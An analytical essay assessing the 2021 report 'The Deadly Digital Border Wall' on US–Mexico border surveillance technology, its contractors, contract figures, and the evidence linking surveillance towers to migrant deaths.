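# "The Deadly Digital Border Wall" (2021), a report by Mijente, Just Futures Law and the No Border Wall Coalition

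## What the report is and what it means by a digital border wall

*The Deadly Digital Border Wall* is a short report on surveillance technology at the border between the United States and Mexico, released on 28 October 2021 by three American immigrant-rights groups, Mijente, Just Futures Law and the No Border Wall Coalition. The groups argue that the towers, sensors, drones and databases that politicians call a "smart" alternative to a physical wall amount to a wall themselves. They say this digital wall drives migrants to their deaths, enriches contractors and should lose its public funding. LaSusa (2021) covered the report the same day for the legal news service Law360, in *Biden's 'Deadly Digital Border Wall' Slammed In New Report*.

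Mijente is a national organising network for Latinx and Chicanx people. It runs No Tech for ICE, a campaign against companies that sell technology to the border police and to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests, detains and deports people inside the country. Just Futures Law is a legal organisation that supports immigrants' rights and criminal-justice activists. The Rio Grande Valley No Border Wall Coalition joins communities and partner organisations in southern Texas that oppose border walls and militarisation. The three groups thank several partners for research: Empower, a firm that investigates companies for civil-society groups; the Ida B. Wells JUST Data Lab at Princeton University, directed by the sociologist Ruha Benjamin; and a Colorado College summer institute, led by Eric Popkin, that trains students to do research for immigrant-rights campaigns.

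The three groups wrote the report for activists, organisers and residents of the border region, using government contracting data and interviews with migrants and border residents. The report relies mainly on the contracts, and many footnotes give a contract number that a reader can look up. The interviews appear only as a few quotations, and the report does not include the number of people interviewed or explain how the researchers chose them. Mijente had worked from contracts before. Chavez (2019), in *Anduril's New Border Surveillance Contract With the US Marine Corps & CBP*, published redacted papers that Mijente had obtained from US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that polices the border. Mijente took them to be records of purchases of towers and drones built by Anduril, a young defence company, although Anduril's name did not appear in them.

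### The setting, and the claim that Biden continued Trump's policy

On 20 January 2021, his first day in office, President Joe Biden paused construction of Donald Trump's border wall. He also ended the national emergency that Trump had declared at the border, as Truthout's *Biden Is Rejecting Trump's Border Wall* recounts, and proposed an immigration bill, the US Citizenship Act of 2021. *Smart Borders or a Humane World?*, by Aizeki, Boyce and colleagues, quotes the bill's call for "smart technology" to "manage and secure the southern border". The bill, which Congress never passed, would also have authorised the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the parent department of CBP and ICE, to check that the technology served legitimate purposes. Jacinta González of Mijente told Truthout that the group welcomed decisive action on immigration but saw "red flags" in the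 border-security plans and in the administration's closeness to the technology industry.

By October the groups had settled on the harder line they had taken in a joint letter that February, that Biden's border technology was an extension of Trump's build-up. The evidence from 2021 supports them on equipment. Guerrero, in *Biden's Invisible Border Wall*, found that the administration had cancelled the expansion of the physical wall but kept the tower contracts it inherited, and was asking Congress for more Border Patrol money, partly for surveillance. Guerrero's source for the statement that no technology was being dropped was Julie Mao of Just Futures Law, so that statement is hardly independent. But Phippen (2021), in *A $10-Million Scarecrow*, a Politico magazine investigation, reached much the same conclusion. Trump's CBP had signed the main deal with Anduril in 2020, and Biden kept it.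 He also kept Title 42, the public-health law that Trump had used to turn away asylum seekers.

Phippen's account also supports the groups' case by showing that border technology was part of Trump's programme before Biden adopted it as an alternative. When Trump ended the 2018–19 government shutdown, which he had begun to get money for his wall, he said his walls were "not medieval walls" but "smart walls" with sensors and monitors. Democrats had been offering money for such equipment instead of a barrier.

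The report's thesis is weaker as a description of Biden's whole policy. Stopping the wall was a real change, and so was a bill that paired border technology with a path to citizenship. The phrase "same anti-immigrant logic" is a judgment about motives, which contracts cannot settle. Trump is also an odd starting point, because Biden continued a policy of both parties that Trump had enlarged. The report traces the digital wall back through four administrations, and some of the equipment is older still. SBInet, a chain of radar and camera towers that Boeing began building in Arizona under George W. Bush, failed its early tests, and the Obama administration ended it in 2011 and invited bids for a successor. CBP's *Privacy Impact Assessment* for SBInet already classed remote cameras and ground sensors as "legacy" systems.

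### Fourteen technologies in three groups

"The Deadly Digital Border Wall" uses the term "digital border wall" for a set of technologies that it describes as "an attempt at total surveillance along the border and far into the interior". It sorts fourteen technologies under three headings. "Digital wall" covers visible hardware (towers, drones and licence plate readers). "Biometrics" covers systems that recognise people by physical traits such as fingerprints, faces and DNA. "Hacking and tracking" covers searches of phones and vehicles, location data that the government buys, and buried ground sensors, which do not identify anyone and would fit better with the towers.

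The towers differ mainly in who monitors them. Integrated fixed towers, which the Israeli company Elbit Systems built in Arizona, stand 80 to 140 feet tall and carry radar and day and night cameras. They send what they detect to a command centre, where an operator tries to identify it. Remote video surveillance systems are cameras on towers or buildings that agents steer from a station of the Border Patrol, CBP's force between the official crossings. In a mobile system, the cameras sit on a telescoping mast on a truck, with the operator inside.

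Anduril's solar-powered, 33-foot towers automate surveillance. Phippen saw a demonstration in California in which two employees walked across a field half a mile away. The software drew green boxes around them and labelled each with its estimate, "PERSON 90%". At the border, the same detection would send an alert and map coordinates to agents' phones. The appeal is fewer false alarms than with SBInet, whose radar had reacted to deer, cattle and even tumbleweed. An Anduril executive told Phippen that engineers had spent a week retraining the software because cyclists kept triggering it at one spot. The demonstration took place on open grass. When Phippen asked what would happen if the two men went into the trees, the executive said the tower would detect them when they came out.

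CBP flies large Predator B drones. Agents also use small drones, under 55 pounds, to follow people over ground that is hard to reach. The Border Patrol monitors alarms from the ground sensors and dispatches agents through a program called Intelligent Computer Assisted Detection (ICAD). Licence plate readers photograph passing cars and log the time and place, and software links the plate to the car's owner. CBP has these readers at crossing lanes and inland checkpoints. ICE instead pays for access to Vigilant Solutions' commercial database, which pools billions of plate records from private businesses and local police.

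The biometric systems rely on IDENT, the department-wide database that compares fingerprints, faces and irises with stored records. The three groups say it covers more than 260 million people. *Biometric Identity System* (2023), an audit by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, gave a figure of over 290 million identities. At ports of entry, CBP also compares a new photograph of a traveller with the picture in a passport or visa file.

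The largest concern in *The Deadly Digital Border Wall* was HART, a planned replacement for IDENT that would link faces, fingerprints, irises, DNA profiles and voice prints in a single record. DHS first expected HART to start working in December 2018, according to Biometric Update's *DHS's biometric programs hampered by shifting priorities and budget shortfalls*. Kimery (2026), in *DHS biometric overhaul remains tied to Thales as HART deadline passes*, reported that by October 2026 another deadline had passed and IDENT was still the current system. GAO's findings supported the concern about privacy. It found that DHS had fully met only five of the twelve privacy requirements it examined, and that the official privacy assessment did not properly describe whose data HART would hold and who would receive it.

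CBP One, a phone app launched in October 2020, collected asylum seekers' personal details, location and photograph before they reached a crossing, and compared the photograph with CBP's records. The second Trump administration ended its use for asylum appointments in January 2025 and relaunched it that March as CBP Home, which people can use to tell the government they are leaving the country.

The fullest description of phone searches comes from the government, in CBP's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the U.S. Border Patrol Digital Forensics Programs* (2020). According to the assessment, technicians copy the device. A "logical" copy contains live files such as messages, contacts and call logs, while a "physical" copy reproduces the storage bit by bit and may recover deleted material too. The copy stays on a separate local network. Agents put the parts they judge relevant on an encrypted drive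 and transfer them to PenLink, a program that files them under a case number and makes them searchable across the Border Patrol. CBP counts vehicles among the devices it may copy.

Agencies can get location data without access to the phone. Venntel gathers it from ordinary smartphone apps and sells it to agencies including CBP and ICE. CBP has described using such data to spot people between official crossings and to find new trails. The data doesn't include names, but the report cites research that identified people 95% of the time from four points of place and time.

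### From a sensor alarm to a database entry

Suppose someone walks past a buried sensor in southern Texas at night. An alarm appears at a Border Patrol command centre, where an agent checks any camera that covers the spot and alerts colleagues on patrol. They follow the tracks and arrest the person. At the station, they open e3, the Border Patrol's arrest-processing software, take the person's fingerprints, and photograph their face and irises.

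From that moment, several systems hold the person's data. The e3 software sends the biometrics in real time to IDENT and to the case-management system that ICE uses for deportations. A search of IDENT can turn up an earlier arrest, including one in Mexico, because the Mexican authorities share biometric records in bulk. Agents also enter the person's name, date of birth and document number in ICAD, and CBP keeps these alongside the original sensor data. Since 2020, CBP and ICE have taken DNA from non-citizens aged 14 to 79 whom they apprehend, without asking for consent, and the FBI stores the profiles in its national criminal database. The practice has since grown greatly. Kimery (2026), in *Immigration enforcement drives surge in FBI DNA database*, reports a Georgetown estimate that ICE alone submitted nearly 920,000 profiles in 2025.

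In practice, agents often could not respond to alerts. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CBP Has Improved Southwest Border Technology, but Significant Challenges Remain* (2021), an audit that the three groups cite, drew on fieldwork from October 2019 to February 2020. Many officials told the auditors that agents were busy with other duties. During the surge of families in 2019, more than 60% of the agents at the McAllen station in Texas were processing and guarding detainees full-time while the sensors kept sending alarms. Tower crews also could not share live video with the next station when a group walked into its area, so agents described what they saw over the radio.

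### Is the concept too wide?

"The Deadly Digital Border Wall" counts desert sensors, face scans at airports and a licence plate database that ICE searches in Chicago as parts of the digital border wall. Other critics of the same technology define the wall more narrowly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, uses the phrase "virtual wall" only for surveillance along the border itself and treats ports of entry, local police and data held in the cloud as separate subjects.

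The case for the wide concept rests on shared databases. Border arrests and airport photographs both feed IDENT, which CBP, ICE and dozens of other federal and foreign partners use, according to Biometric Update's *DHS's biometric power shift raises oversight concerns*. A record made at the border can therefore be used at a traffic stop years later. In its privacy assessment for plate readers, CBP (2020) itself describes them as one part of a "combination of surveillance systems" for detecting, identifying, apprehending and removing people. The agency also has a mapping program that combines several enforcement systems with live sensor alerts, MeriTalk reports. Scholars have proposed similar ideas. Villa-Nicholas, in *Data Borders*, counts biometric records as part of a "virtual border wall", and in UC Irvine's *Transgressing Borders* Ana Muñiz describes how data-sharing among police forces,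 federal agencies and foreign governments extends border control inland and abroad.

The inspector general, however, found that CBP had developed nearly every surveillance platform and enforcement application separately, as a stand-alone system. Elbit's towers and the remote video towers could not exchange information, so staff watched them on separate equipment. At some checkpoints, slow connections delayed licence plate alerts until the stolen car had gone. CBP had installed only about 28% of the major surveillance systems in its 2014 plan, though that figure somewhat understates what was in place because it leaves out Anduril's towers and the small drones, which CBP had since decided to fund. Even so, a patchwork of ageing cameras is far from the total system that "The Deadly Digital Border Wall" describes in its conclusion, in which every person, car and animal would raise an alarm. The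 conclusion is wrong about animals even as a description of the aim, because the autonomous towers are meant largely to avoid alerting agents to cattle, as the report's own page on them makes clear.

The two sides are mostly describing different parts of the surveillance system. Towers and sensors detect people in the desert without identifying them, and databases are used to identify them after an arrest. A single "wall" is therefore a fair description of what happens to a migrant who is arrested. It fits much less well for an airline passenger or a driver whose plate ICE looks up, and different laws and agencies govern those cases. The broad definition also weakens the argument, because the evidence that surveillance leads to deaths concerns towers in the Arizona desert, while the title applies "deadly" to everything in the catalogue, including face matching at airports.

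Since 2021, identification systems have moved closer to what the report describes. Kimery (2026) reports in *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* that ICE is building a common data and AI layer across its enforcement systems and had deployed twelve AI applications by October 2026. A month earlier, Kimery (2026) reported in *US House intelligence report urges CBP to use land border biometrics* that the House Intelligence Committee wants CBP to collect more biometrics at land crossings so that it can track travellers and "build profiles".

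### How far to trust the catalogue

The report is a decent guide to how the technology works. Its descriptions of the towers, ICAD and e3 agree with the inspector general's, and its figure for CBP's technology funding from 2017 to 2020 matches the audit. It is less reliable on counts, citations and law.

The page on vehicle forensics, which describes kits that extract call logs, contacts and past destinations from a car's computer, has no usable sources. Its three footnotes, numbers 52 to 54, repeat notes 49 to 51 from the preceding page on phones, so the footnote for a claim that immigration authorities obtained drivers' locations from General Motors cites an article about the harassment of journalists at the border. This looks like a copying mistake. CBP's privacy assessment independently confirms that the Border Patrol may extract data from vehicles, but readers cannot check the details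 from the page's notes.

"The Deadly Digital Border Wall" states that CBP had built 368 remote video towers "as of 2021", but cites an article from August 2019. It places 58 mobile units on the Texas border, but the audit it cites places them along the whole southwest border. It also states that CBP drones watched Black Lives Matter protesters in more than a dozen cities, citing a New York Times article whose headline refers to "aerial surveillance" in 15 cities, a term that also covers planes and helicopters. Correcting these errors would not change the argument much.

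"The Deadly Digital Border Wall" makes a more serious error about the law when it says that agents may go through any device within 100 miles of the border, citing a television network's 2017 news story. Immigration law lets officers board and search vehicles without a warrant for people who may be in the country unlawfully, within a "reasonable distance" of the border, which a regulation sets at up to 100 miles. That provision gives no power to search phones. Neither does the appeals ruling the report mentions, *Alasaad v. Mayorkas* (February 2021). Travellers brought that case over searches at ports of entry, and the court held that officers need neither a warrant nor probable cause to search devices at the border, and need no suspicion for a basic search by hand.

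CBP describes its authority more narrowly than the report does. It says agents may search devices without a warrant when people cross the border, at its "functional equivalent", such as an international airport, and at the "extended border", a doctrine that covers some searches shortly after a crossing. Anywhere else, agents need a warrant or consent unless the device is abandoned or there is an emergency. By the report's figure, about two-thirds of Americans live within the 100-mile zone, so its wording implies that agents can access the phones of most people in the country, which neither the statute nor the ruling allows.

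## What the report says about contractors, and how the industry has grown

Most entries in the catalogue name the company that supplies the technology, and many give the value of its contract. From these, Mijente, Just Futures Law and the No Border Wall Coalition argue that the digital wall is "a for-profit industry". They say companies win large contracts, then use money and connections to steer later government spending towards their own interests and away from what the border needs. The report documents the contracts in detail but gives little evidence of influence beyond donations to Trump from Anduril's founder and one of its backers. It asserts, but does not show, that border technology is "a naked attempt to amass millions in profits for military contractors".

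The report's closest thing to an argument that contractors set the government's priorities is a quote from Roberto Lopez of the No Border Wall Coalition. He objects that million-dollar towers are going up in colonias, poor settlements near the border where the government has neglected electricity, water and sewers. That is a fair complaint about the priorities, but it doesn't show that contractors set them.

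### What the 2021 contract figures mean

The three groups give these values for the main contracts:

| Company | What it supplies | Value in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Anduril | Autonomous surveillance towers | $250 million through 2025 |
| General Atomics | Operation and upkeep of Predator B drones | $250 million through 2023 |
| Elbit Systems | Integrated fixed towers | Up to $239 million, from 2014 |
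| General Dynamics | More remote video towers | $153 million through 2023 |
| Northrop Grumman | First stage of HART | $143 million |
| Tactical Micro | Truck-mounted cameras | $80 million |
| Motorola Solutions | CBP's licence plate readers | $54.6 million |
| Thomson Reuters | ICE's access to the Vigilant plate database | $22.8 million through 2026 |

The eight add up to about $1.2 billion over more than a decade. But a contract's headline value is often the most the government may spend under it. Anduril's was an "indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity" contract, under which CBP commits money only when it places an order. Other kinds of contract can include optional years that the agency never uses.

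The amount awarded can be far smaller than a contract's potential value. In 2023 CBP chose three companies to build and upgrade towers, and Defense Daily's *CBP Awards New Surveillance Tower Contracts To ATSC, GD, Elbit* put the awards at $20.5 million to $23.9 million each, about $68 million in all. Elbit describes its contract as worth $1.8 billion in ASDNews' *Elbit America Brings Proven Counter-Intrusion Systems to U.S* (2025), and General Dynamics also cites a place on a potential $1.8 billion contract, according to ExecutiveBiz. The companies apparently share one ceiling, so adding the two figures would count the same money twice.

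A contract ceiling can also turn out too low. In December 2025 CBP ordered $363 million of towers from Anduril. The award data in OrangeSlices' *Anduril scores 1-year $363M SBIR Phase III Autonomous Surveillance Towers IDIQ task* show that the order was under the same 2020 contract that the report lists at $250 million, so CBP must have raised the ceiling after the report came out in 2021.

### Anduril

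Palmer Luckey, who had co-founded the virtual-reality company Oculus, started Anduril in 2017. Peter Thiel helped fund it, and executives joined from his data company Palantir, whose software ICE uses in workplace raids and to identify people for deportation. The three groups say Anduril's border pilot began in 2018 with four towers in San Diego. Anduril's own account, which MilitaryLeak (2024) reprinted, describes five towers in 2019. CBP made the towers a permanent programme in 2020. By the time of the report, the agency had 60 towers and planned to have 200 by fiscal year 2022.

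CBP has deployed more than 350 of the standard towers, according to Defense Daily's *CBP Awards Anduril $363 Million For Extended Range Surveillance Towers*. The December 2025 order is for more than 200 of a larger model, at no more than about $1.8 million each. Anduril had delivered over 40 of them when it announced the deal. In a statement carried by Unmanned Airspace, the company says the new tower is 80 feet tall and can detect and track objects more than five miles away. The standard tower can detect a person up to 1.7 miles away, according to company materials cited by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF).

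Anduril's claims about results are harder to assess. In 2024 it said that its towers had "identified and interdicted" hundreds of thousands of border crossings. In a later statement, in HSToday's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Set to Purchase 200 Extended Range Sentry*, it said only that they had identified that many. The later wording is more accurate because only agents can stop a crossing. Neither statement includes the number of arrests or an estimate of how many people agents would have found without the towers.

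Anduril publicly responds to critics by saying that the towers bring "security and humanitarian benefits" and that both parties in Congress paid for them. The second point is true. Luckey told CNBC after the 2024 election that Anduril "did well under Trump, and we did better under Biden". The Nation (2025) counted $32.3 billion in border and immigration enforcement contracts during Biden's four years, compared with $20.9 billion from 2017 to 2020, though those totals include detention as well as technology. But bipartisan funding does not rebut the report, which blames both parties.

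### Donations, lobbying and the 2025 tower rule

Eight months before the report, Mijente co-published *Biden's Border* (Miller and Buxton, 2021), a briefing that covers contractors' political influence in much more detail. Miller and Buxton used public donation records to study thirteen large border and detention contractors. They found that the companies' owners and top employees gave $5.36 million to Biden's 2020 campaign and $1.73 million to Trump's. Guerrero and The Nation both repeated the three-to-one comparison as if the companies themselves had given the money, which federal law forbids.

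The comparison is a poor guide to donations from companies that build border towers. Employees of Deloitte, a consulting firm, and IBM, a computer company, gave more than half of the Biden money, and both companies have many other clients. Without them the ratio falls below two to one. Employees of Elbit, General Dynamics and General Atomics, which make the older towers and the large drones, together gave Biden about $479,000, or 9% of the total. Elbit employees gave each candidate a little over $5,500. The thirteen companies in the comparison do not include Anduril.

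The donations to members of the three congressional committees that write and fund border policy are more relevant. They came to nearly $10 million, mostly through the companies' political action committees. The motive is still uncertain, because the appropriations committees also fund the military, where General Dynamics and Lockheed Martin earn most of their revenue. Miller and Buxton acknowledge that the donations relate to each company's whole business and that the reasons for the shift to Biden are hard to establish. They also found that donations tend to move towards the party in power, which suggests that contractors want access to whoever governs but can't show that a donation produced a contract.

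Anduril spent $260,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2021, about half of what it spent in all of 2020, and twelve of its seventeen lobbyists were former government officials, as Guerrero reported. There is also evidence that officials have asked companies for direction. At an industry day for SBInet in 2005, Michael Jackson, the deputy head of DHS and a former Lockheed Martin executive, told would-be contractors, "We're inviting you to tell us how to run our organization."

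The best evidence for the report's claim about contractors' influence came four years later. The 2025 spending law allowed CBP to buy only towers that had passed the agency's test of "autonomous capabilities", and CBP confirmed to The Intercept for *Trump's Big Beautiful Gift to Anduril* (2025) that Anduril was then the only approved vendor. Luckey had hosted fundraisers for Trump, and Trae Stephens, a co-founder, had served on Trump's 2016 transition team. The Intercept found that the law's definition of "autonomous" reads like a description of Anduril's product. It did not show that Anduril helped write the definition, and the company did not respond to The Intercept's questions.

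Anduril's exclusive position lasted about nine months. Intelligence Community News' *GDIT's autonomous surveillance towers attain CBP certification* reports that General Dynamics announced on 22 April 2026 that its towers had passed the test too. General Dynamics had spent its own money on a new solar-powered model to compete with Anduril and Elbit, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border*. Elbit says its new towers in the Del Rio area of Texas operate autonomously, but that is the company's description, not a CBP certification. Anduril won its $363 million order while it was still, as far as the public announcements show, the only approved vendor. The order went through a federal programme for small-business innovation, and Bloomberg Law's *Anduril's Border Surveillance Tower Leads R&D Program Contracts* (2026) found that it was much larger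 than other companies' awards under the programme.

### From about 480 towers to a planned 2,300

The report's counts for 2021 add up to 483 towers: 368 remote video towers, 55 Elbit towers and 60 Anduril towers. The total is approximate because the first two numbers date from 2019. GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment*, published in June 2026, covers the same families of tower on all US borders and gives the number in the field as 803. Another passage in it gives 830, which Reason and Gullo (2026) repeat in *An Explosion of Surveillance Towers is Coming to U.S. Borders*. The lower figure is the better one to use because GAO adds 1,497 planned towers to it to reach the total of 2,300 by March 2034.

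According to GAO, CBP officials said that the 1,497 new towers would be long-range models for coastal and maritime areas, although Reason's headline summary places this expansion on the border with Mexico. The programme had previously been working towards a notional 350 towers. Officials expect about $1 billion from the 2025 law to pay for new towers and upgrades to old ones. In the nearer term, a procurement forecast by CBP (2026) describes a single order for about 542 new towers and new equipment for about 348 existing ones.

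"The Deadly Digital Border Wall" correctly warned that Biden's "smart" border would mean more contracts and more towers, and the growth since has been greater than anything in the report's figures.

### Are border communities "test subjects"?

The three groups also claim that border communities are "the test subjects for surveillance everywhere". Their main evidence is CBP's flights over the protests of 2020. They also cite the agency's use of a camera tower in San Diego in 2017 to watch opponents of Trump's wall prototypes. In both cases CBP turned border equipment on people who were not crossing the border, which is serious, but neither case shows that the border was a testing ground. Two of the technologies used at the border came from elsewhere. The Predator B is a version of a military drone, and CBP had flown it for fourteen years by 2020. Elbit first developed the command system used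 in its Arizona towers for Israel's separation wall in the West Bank.

Anduril fits the claim better. It tested its first towers on the border, and the images they collect there help train its software. EFF's *California Coastal Community Must Reject CBP's AI-Powered Surveillance Tower* (2026) quotes a CBP privacy document that mentions keeping images for 30 days but also says that training data "should not be deleted". People who live near a tower may therefore be supplying training data for a commercial product without their consent.

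CBP has also planned towers far from the Mexican border. In April 2026 it was seeking permission to put an Anduril tower on a site 1.5 miles inland, above San Clemente, a Californian city of 62,000 people about 75 miles from the border. CBP said that the tower would watch the sea for smugglers' boats and that it would set the system to avoid scanning homes. When city officials proposed a lease that banned surveillance of neighbourhoods, the agency refused because it wanted to follow smugglers from the beach into the streets. Documents that 404 Media obtained for its article *CBP Is Testing Palmer Luckey's AI-Powered Surveillance Towers in the Great Lakes* describe a planned trial near Canada. In all these places CBP is still the operator, and its stated purpose is border enforcement. These cases support a narrower claim than the report's, that a system first tried on one border is spreading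 to the country's other borders and coasts.

### Do the towers save agents' time?

CBP says it buys towers because agents are scarce and a tower that watches by itself frees them for other work, a reason unrelated to contractors' profits. The agency wrote in 2022 that it expected autonomous systems to reduce the number of people needed to monitor surveillance, and its commissioner, Rodney Scott, made a similar case to Congress in 2026 (Santana, 2026, *Trump's $46 billion 'smart wall' with Mexico bets on AI and scale*). This explanation is plausible, and it addresses a real complaint about the older cameras, which need someone at a screen. But automation helps less with the problem that the inspector general found in Texas, where agents were too busy to respond to the alarms they already had. More towers may just give the same number of agents more alerts.

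The two explanations are compatible, since an agency can want to save labour while its suppliers push for sales. But if saving labour were the main reason, CBP would probably have measured the savings, and auditors have found little sign that it did. EFF quotes GAO's 2017 conclusion that, after more than a billion dollars of spending since 2005, CBP was "not yet positioned to fully quantify the impact" of its border technology. The three groups cite this audit only for the number of camera trucks that CBP planned to buy, and so overlooked some of the best support for their argument that spending does not follow need.

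In 2026, GAO found that the tower programme still had no approved baseline, the agreed set of cost and schedule goals, though DHS had created the programme in 2022. CBP officials blamed fluctuating funding and "directed procurement" of Anduril-type towers, which suggests that the choice of tower was not entirely theirs. To simplify approval, they proposed dropping the analysis of whether the programme was affordable. The existing towers meet all three of the programme's key performance requirements, and the older ones now break down less often or for less time. But those requirements cover detection, availability and data transmission, not whether the towers save agents time or lead to arrests.

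The report comes closest to measuring value when it cites an estimate that each use of a Predator B drone to apprehend people costs $32,000. It gives no equivalent figure for towers, and outside research offers CBP little support. A 2020 study by the research organisation RAND, as Defense One summarises it, found that towers in some places made it harder for agents to catch people, because migrants took detours to avoid the towers. That study predates the large-scale use of autonomous towers. Adding more towers might close off some of those detours or push them farther out.

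## Does border surveillance cause deaths?

The gravest claim in *The Deadly Digital Border Wall* is that border surveillance kills. The report argues that migrants detour around towers to avoid ground that the Border Patrol watches, and that more of them die on the longer, harsher routes that remain. It concludes that Congress adds to the deaths when it pays for surveillance.

"The Deadly Digital Border Wall" argues in a single paragraph that border surveillance causes deaths. It quotes a sentence from a peer-reviewed study of southern Arizona and cites a Border Patrol count of more than 250 migrants whose remains agents found along the border in 2020. The count covers migrant deaths along the whole border, whatever led to them, so it isn't evidence about surveillance, and the argument depends entirely on the Arizona study.

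### The funnel effect and the Arizona study

The "funnel effect" is the hypothesis that enforcement on easy routes pushes migrants onto more remote and dangerous ones. In 1994, the US government adopted a strategy based on this idea, called Prevention Through Deterrence. It concentrated agents and barriers in border cities so that people would have to cross open desert instead. The strategy document said migrants there could find themselves "in mortal danger". Three years later, GAO wrote that if the strategy succeeded, "deaths may increase".

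By the 2010s, most migrants crossing into Arizona were already going through desert. *Mortality, Surveillance and the Tertiary “Funnel Effect” on the U.S.-Mexico Border* (Chambers, Boyce and colleagues, 2021; first published online in 2019) examines whether surveillance equipment was pushing them into even harder terrain. The study covers one busy corridor between the Mexican state of Sonora and Arizona. *Mapping Migration Deaths with GIS Modeling*, an article republished by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, explains the method.

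The researchers divided the landscape into a grid and estimated how much energy a person would use to walk across each part of it. Their formulas, which came from military and archaeological research, accounted for slope, terrain, body weight and walking speed. They mapped the ground visible from each tower and compared the energy needed to walk in view of the towers with the energy needed to stay out of view. They then compared the results with the locations of human remains found before and after the surveillance expanded.

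The study quoted in the report found a significant correlation between the locations of surveillance equipment, migrants' routes and human remains. People were taking longer and more strenuous routes to avoid the towers. The before-and-after comparison makes this better evidence than a map of towers and bodies would be. But it is still a correlation in one corridor, and the quoted sentence does not give the size of the correlation.

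Other evidence supports the claim that migrants avoid towers. In an earlier project, Chambers and Boyce used records from No More Deaths, a humanitarian group that leaves water in the desert, and found that use of its water sites shifted towards more rugged areas between 2012 and 2015. Those records are valuable because they reflect the movements of living people, although they don't isolate the effect of towers. The detours that RAND found in 2020 also suggest that migrants avoid towers.

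The argument applies much less well to other parts of the digital wall. Migrants can avoid a tower if they see it or a guide tells them about it, but they cannot easily avoid buried sensors because, as an anonymous interviewee in *The Deadly Digital Border Wall* says, "you don't know where they are". A fingerprint database also gives migrants no reason to choose one route over another.

### Heat, exertion and the other things that changed

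CBP has for years attributed deaths to summer heat, rugged terrain and smugglers who abandon people, according to a Verge article reproduced on the site thevergetoday. The article argues that heat does not explain why people cross such dangerous ground.

Chambers, Boyce and three other researchers tested the heat explanation in *The contribution of physical exertion to heat-related illness and death* (2023). They analysed 2,744 deaths from heat exposure or an undetermined cause in southern Arizona between 1990 and 2022. They modelled the walk from the border to each site where remains were found and estimated how much the person's core temperature would have risen. Exertion accounted for more of the estimated rise than air temperature did. Earlier work had found that a growing share of migrants were dying in places with more shade and cooler air, which is hard to explain by hotter summers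 alone.

The finding on exertion is indirect. The researchers calculated the rise in body temperature from formulas that already included both exertion and air temperature, so they learned which of the two mattered more in the model at the places where people died. They did not measure what killed those people. They also compared periods of border policy with one another, rather than areas near towers with areas away from them.

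The effect of surveillance is difficult to single out because other border policies changed during those periods too. According to the researchers, the government added walls and remote cameras around smaller border towns between 2000 and 2005. From 2006 to 2013 it added inland checkpoints and fixed towers, and began prosecuting more people for crossing. Between 2014 and 2020 it made asylum much harder to obtain. If deaths moved to harsher terrain over those decades, any of these changes could have contributed.

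Boyce and Chambers (2021), in *The corral apparatus*, largely accept this. They extended the mapping to two major corridors in southern Arizona and found a "meaningful relationship" between enforcement infrastructure and where people died over time. They treated walls, checkpoints and towers as parts of one system, which they say officials built to change migrants' behaviour and not to kill them. That is a reasonable view of how enforcement works in practice, but it means their results support a claim about border enforcement as a whole better than they support the claim about technology in *The Deadly Digital Border Wall*.

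Southern New Mexico shows why it is hard to isolate the effect of surveillance on deaths. Migrant deaths there rose after 2022, while CBP was putting new Anduril towers in the same desert. But in December 2022, Texas sent National Guard troops to El Paso, just across the state line, and they laid razor wire along the river. Title 42 ended in May 2023, and in June 2024 Biden sharply restricted asylum for people who crossed between official ports of entry. Any of these changes could have sent more people into the desert west of El Paso. If the troops were the main cause, soldiers and wire produced the funnel effect in New Mexico. Simply comparing deaths before and after the towers went up would wrongly attribute the whole increase to surveillance. A better test would follow individual towers as they came into use and compare deaths just inside and outside their view.

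### What the death counts can and cannot support

The number of people crossing also affects the number who die. The Border Patrol recorded an average of 359 deaths a year from fiscal year 1998 to 2021 and a record 557 in 2021, according to The Conversation's *Crossing the US-Mexico border is deadlier than ever for migrants*. The 2021 total was more than twice the 2020 figure that *The Deadly Digital Border Wall* cites. Crossings rose sharply in 2021, while the tower network did not double in size.

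The researchers respond by looking at the death rate. In southern Arizona, deaths per 100,000 Border Patrol apprehensions rose from 43 in 2002 to 316 in 2020. This is some of the best evidence that crossing there became more dangerous, and such a large rise is unlikely to be just an artefact of the data. But apprehensions are a poor substitute for crossings, which nobody can count. If agents caught a smaller share of migrants, the rate would rise even if the journey were no more dangerous.

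Death counts are also uncertain. According to GIJN, the medical examiner who covers southern Arizona recorded 227 migrant deaths in 2020. The Border Patrol's figure of just over 250 for the entire border was almost certainly too low, since it would leave very few deaths for Texas, New Mexico and California. No More Deaths' *US-Mexico Border Death Database*, which combines local records with Border Patrol data, calls the agency's datasets "very flawed" and warns that thousands of missing people do not appear in any count.

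A body found in one year may also belong to someone who died much earlier. CBP listed 895 deaths for 2022, but 131 of those were skeletal remains of unknown date. Where remains are found also depends on where people go. Hikers, ranchers and volunteers mostly keep to lower ground near roads, and the Air Force restricts access to a large bombing range in Arizona. Chambers and his co-authors acknowledge this bias but say it stayed much the same throughout the period they studied. If so, the bias should not have created the shift towards remote areas and may have hidden part of it.

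A more dangerous route does not necessarily mean more deaths, because the death toll also depends on how many people cross. If surveillance raised the risk per person by half but a third of migrants decided not to come, the number of deaths would stay the same. RAND thought the towers' main effect was probably deterrence, though some of the people deterred from one valley will try the next. Supporters of the funnel hypothesis reply that three decades of deterrence have not stopped people from attempting to cross the desert. Many probably do still come, but no one has published an estimate of how many the towers deter.

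The researchers are open about their politics. Boyce wants the government to demilitarise the border, and he, Aizeki and others wrote the call for a "humane world" that the three groups endorsed. An ally of the groups therefore co-wrote the main scientific source for *The Deadly Digital Border Wall*. This is no reason to dismiss a peer-reviewed study, especially when RAND found similar detours, but it makes a replication by people without a stake in the argument more valuable.

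### Deaths within range of the towers

The largest body of evidence so far on deaths near the towers comes from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review and Times of San Diego. *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026) reported the main results in September 2026. The reporters compared nearly 4,000 places where people had found migrants' remains since 2015 with the locations of nearly 600 towers. More than 1,050 of the dead lay within a tower's advertised range, and nearly two-thirds of the towers had at least one of these deaths within range. More than 110 of the dead were within range of Anduril's autonomous towers, the earliest of which in the analysis dated from 2021.

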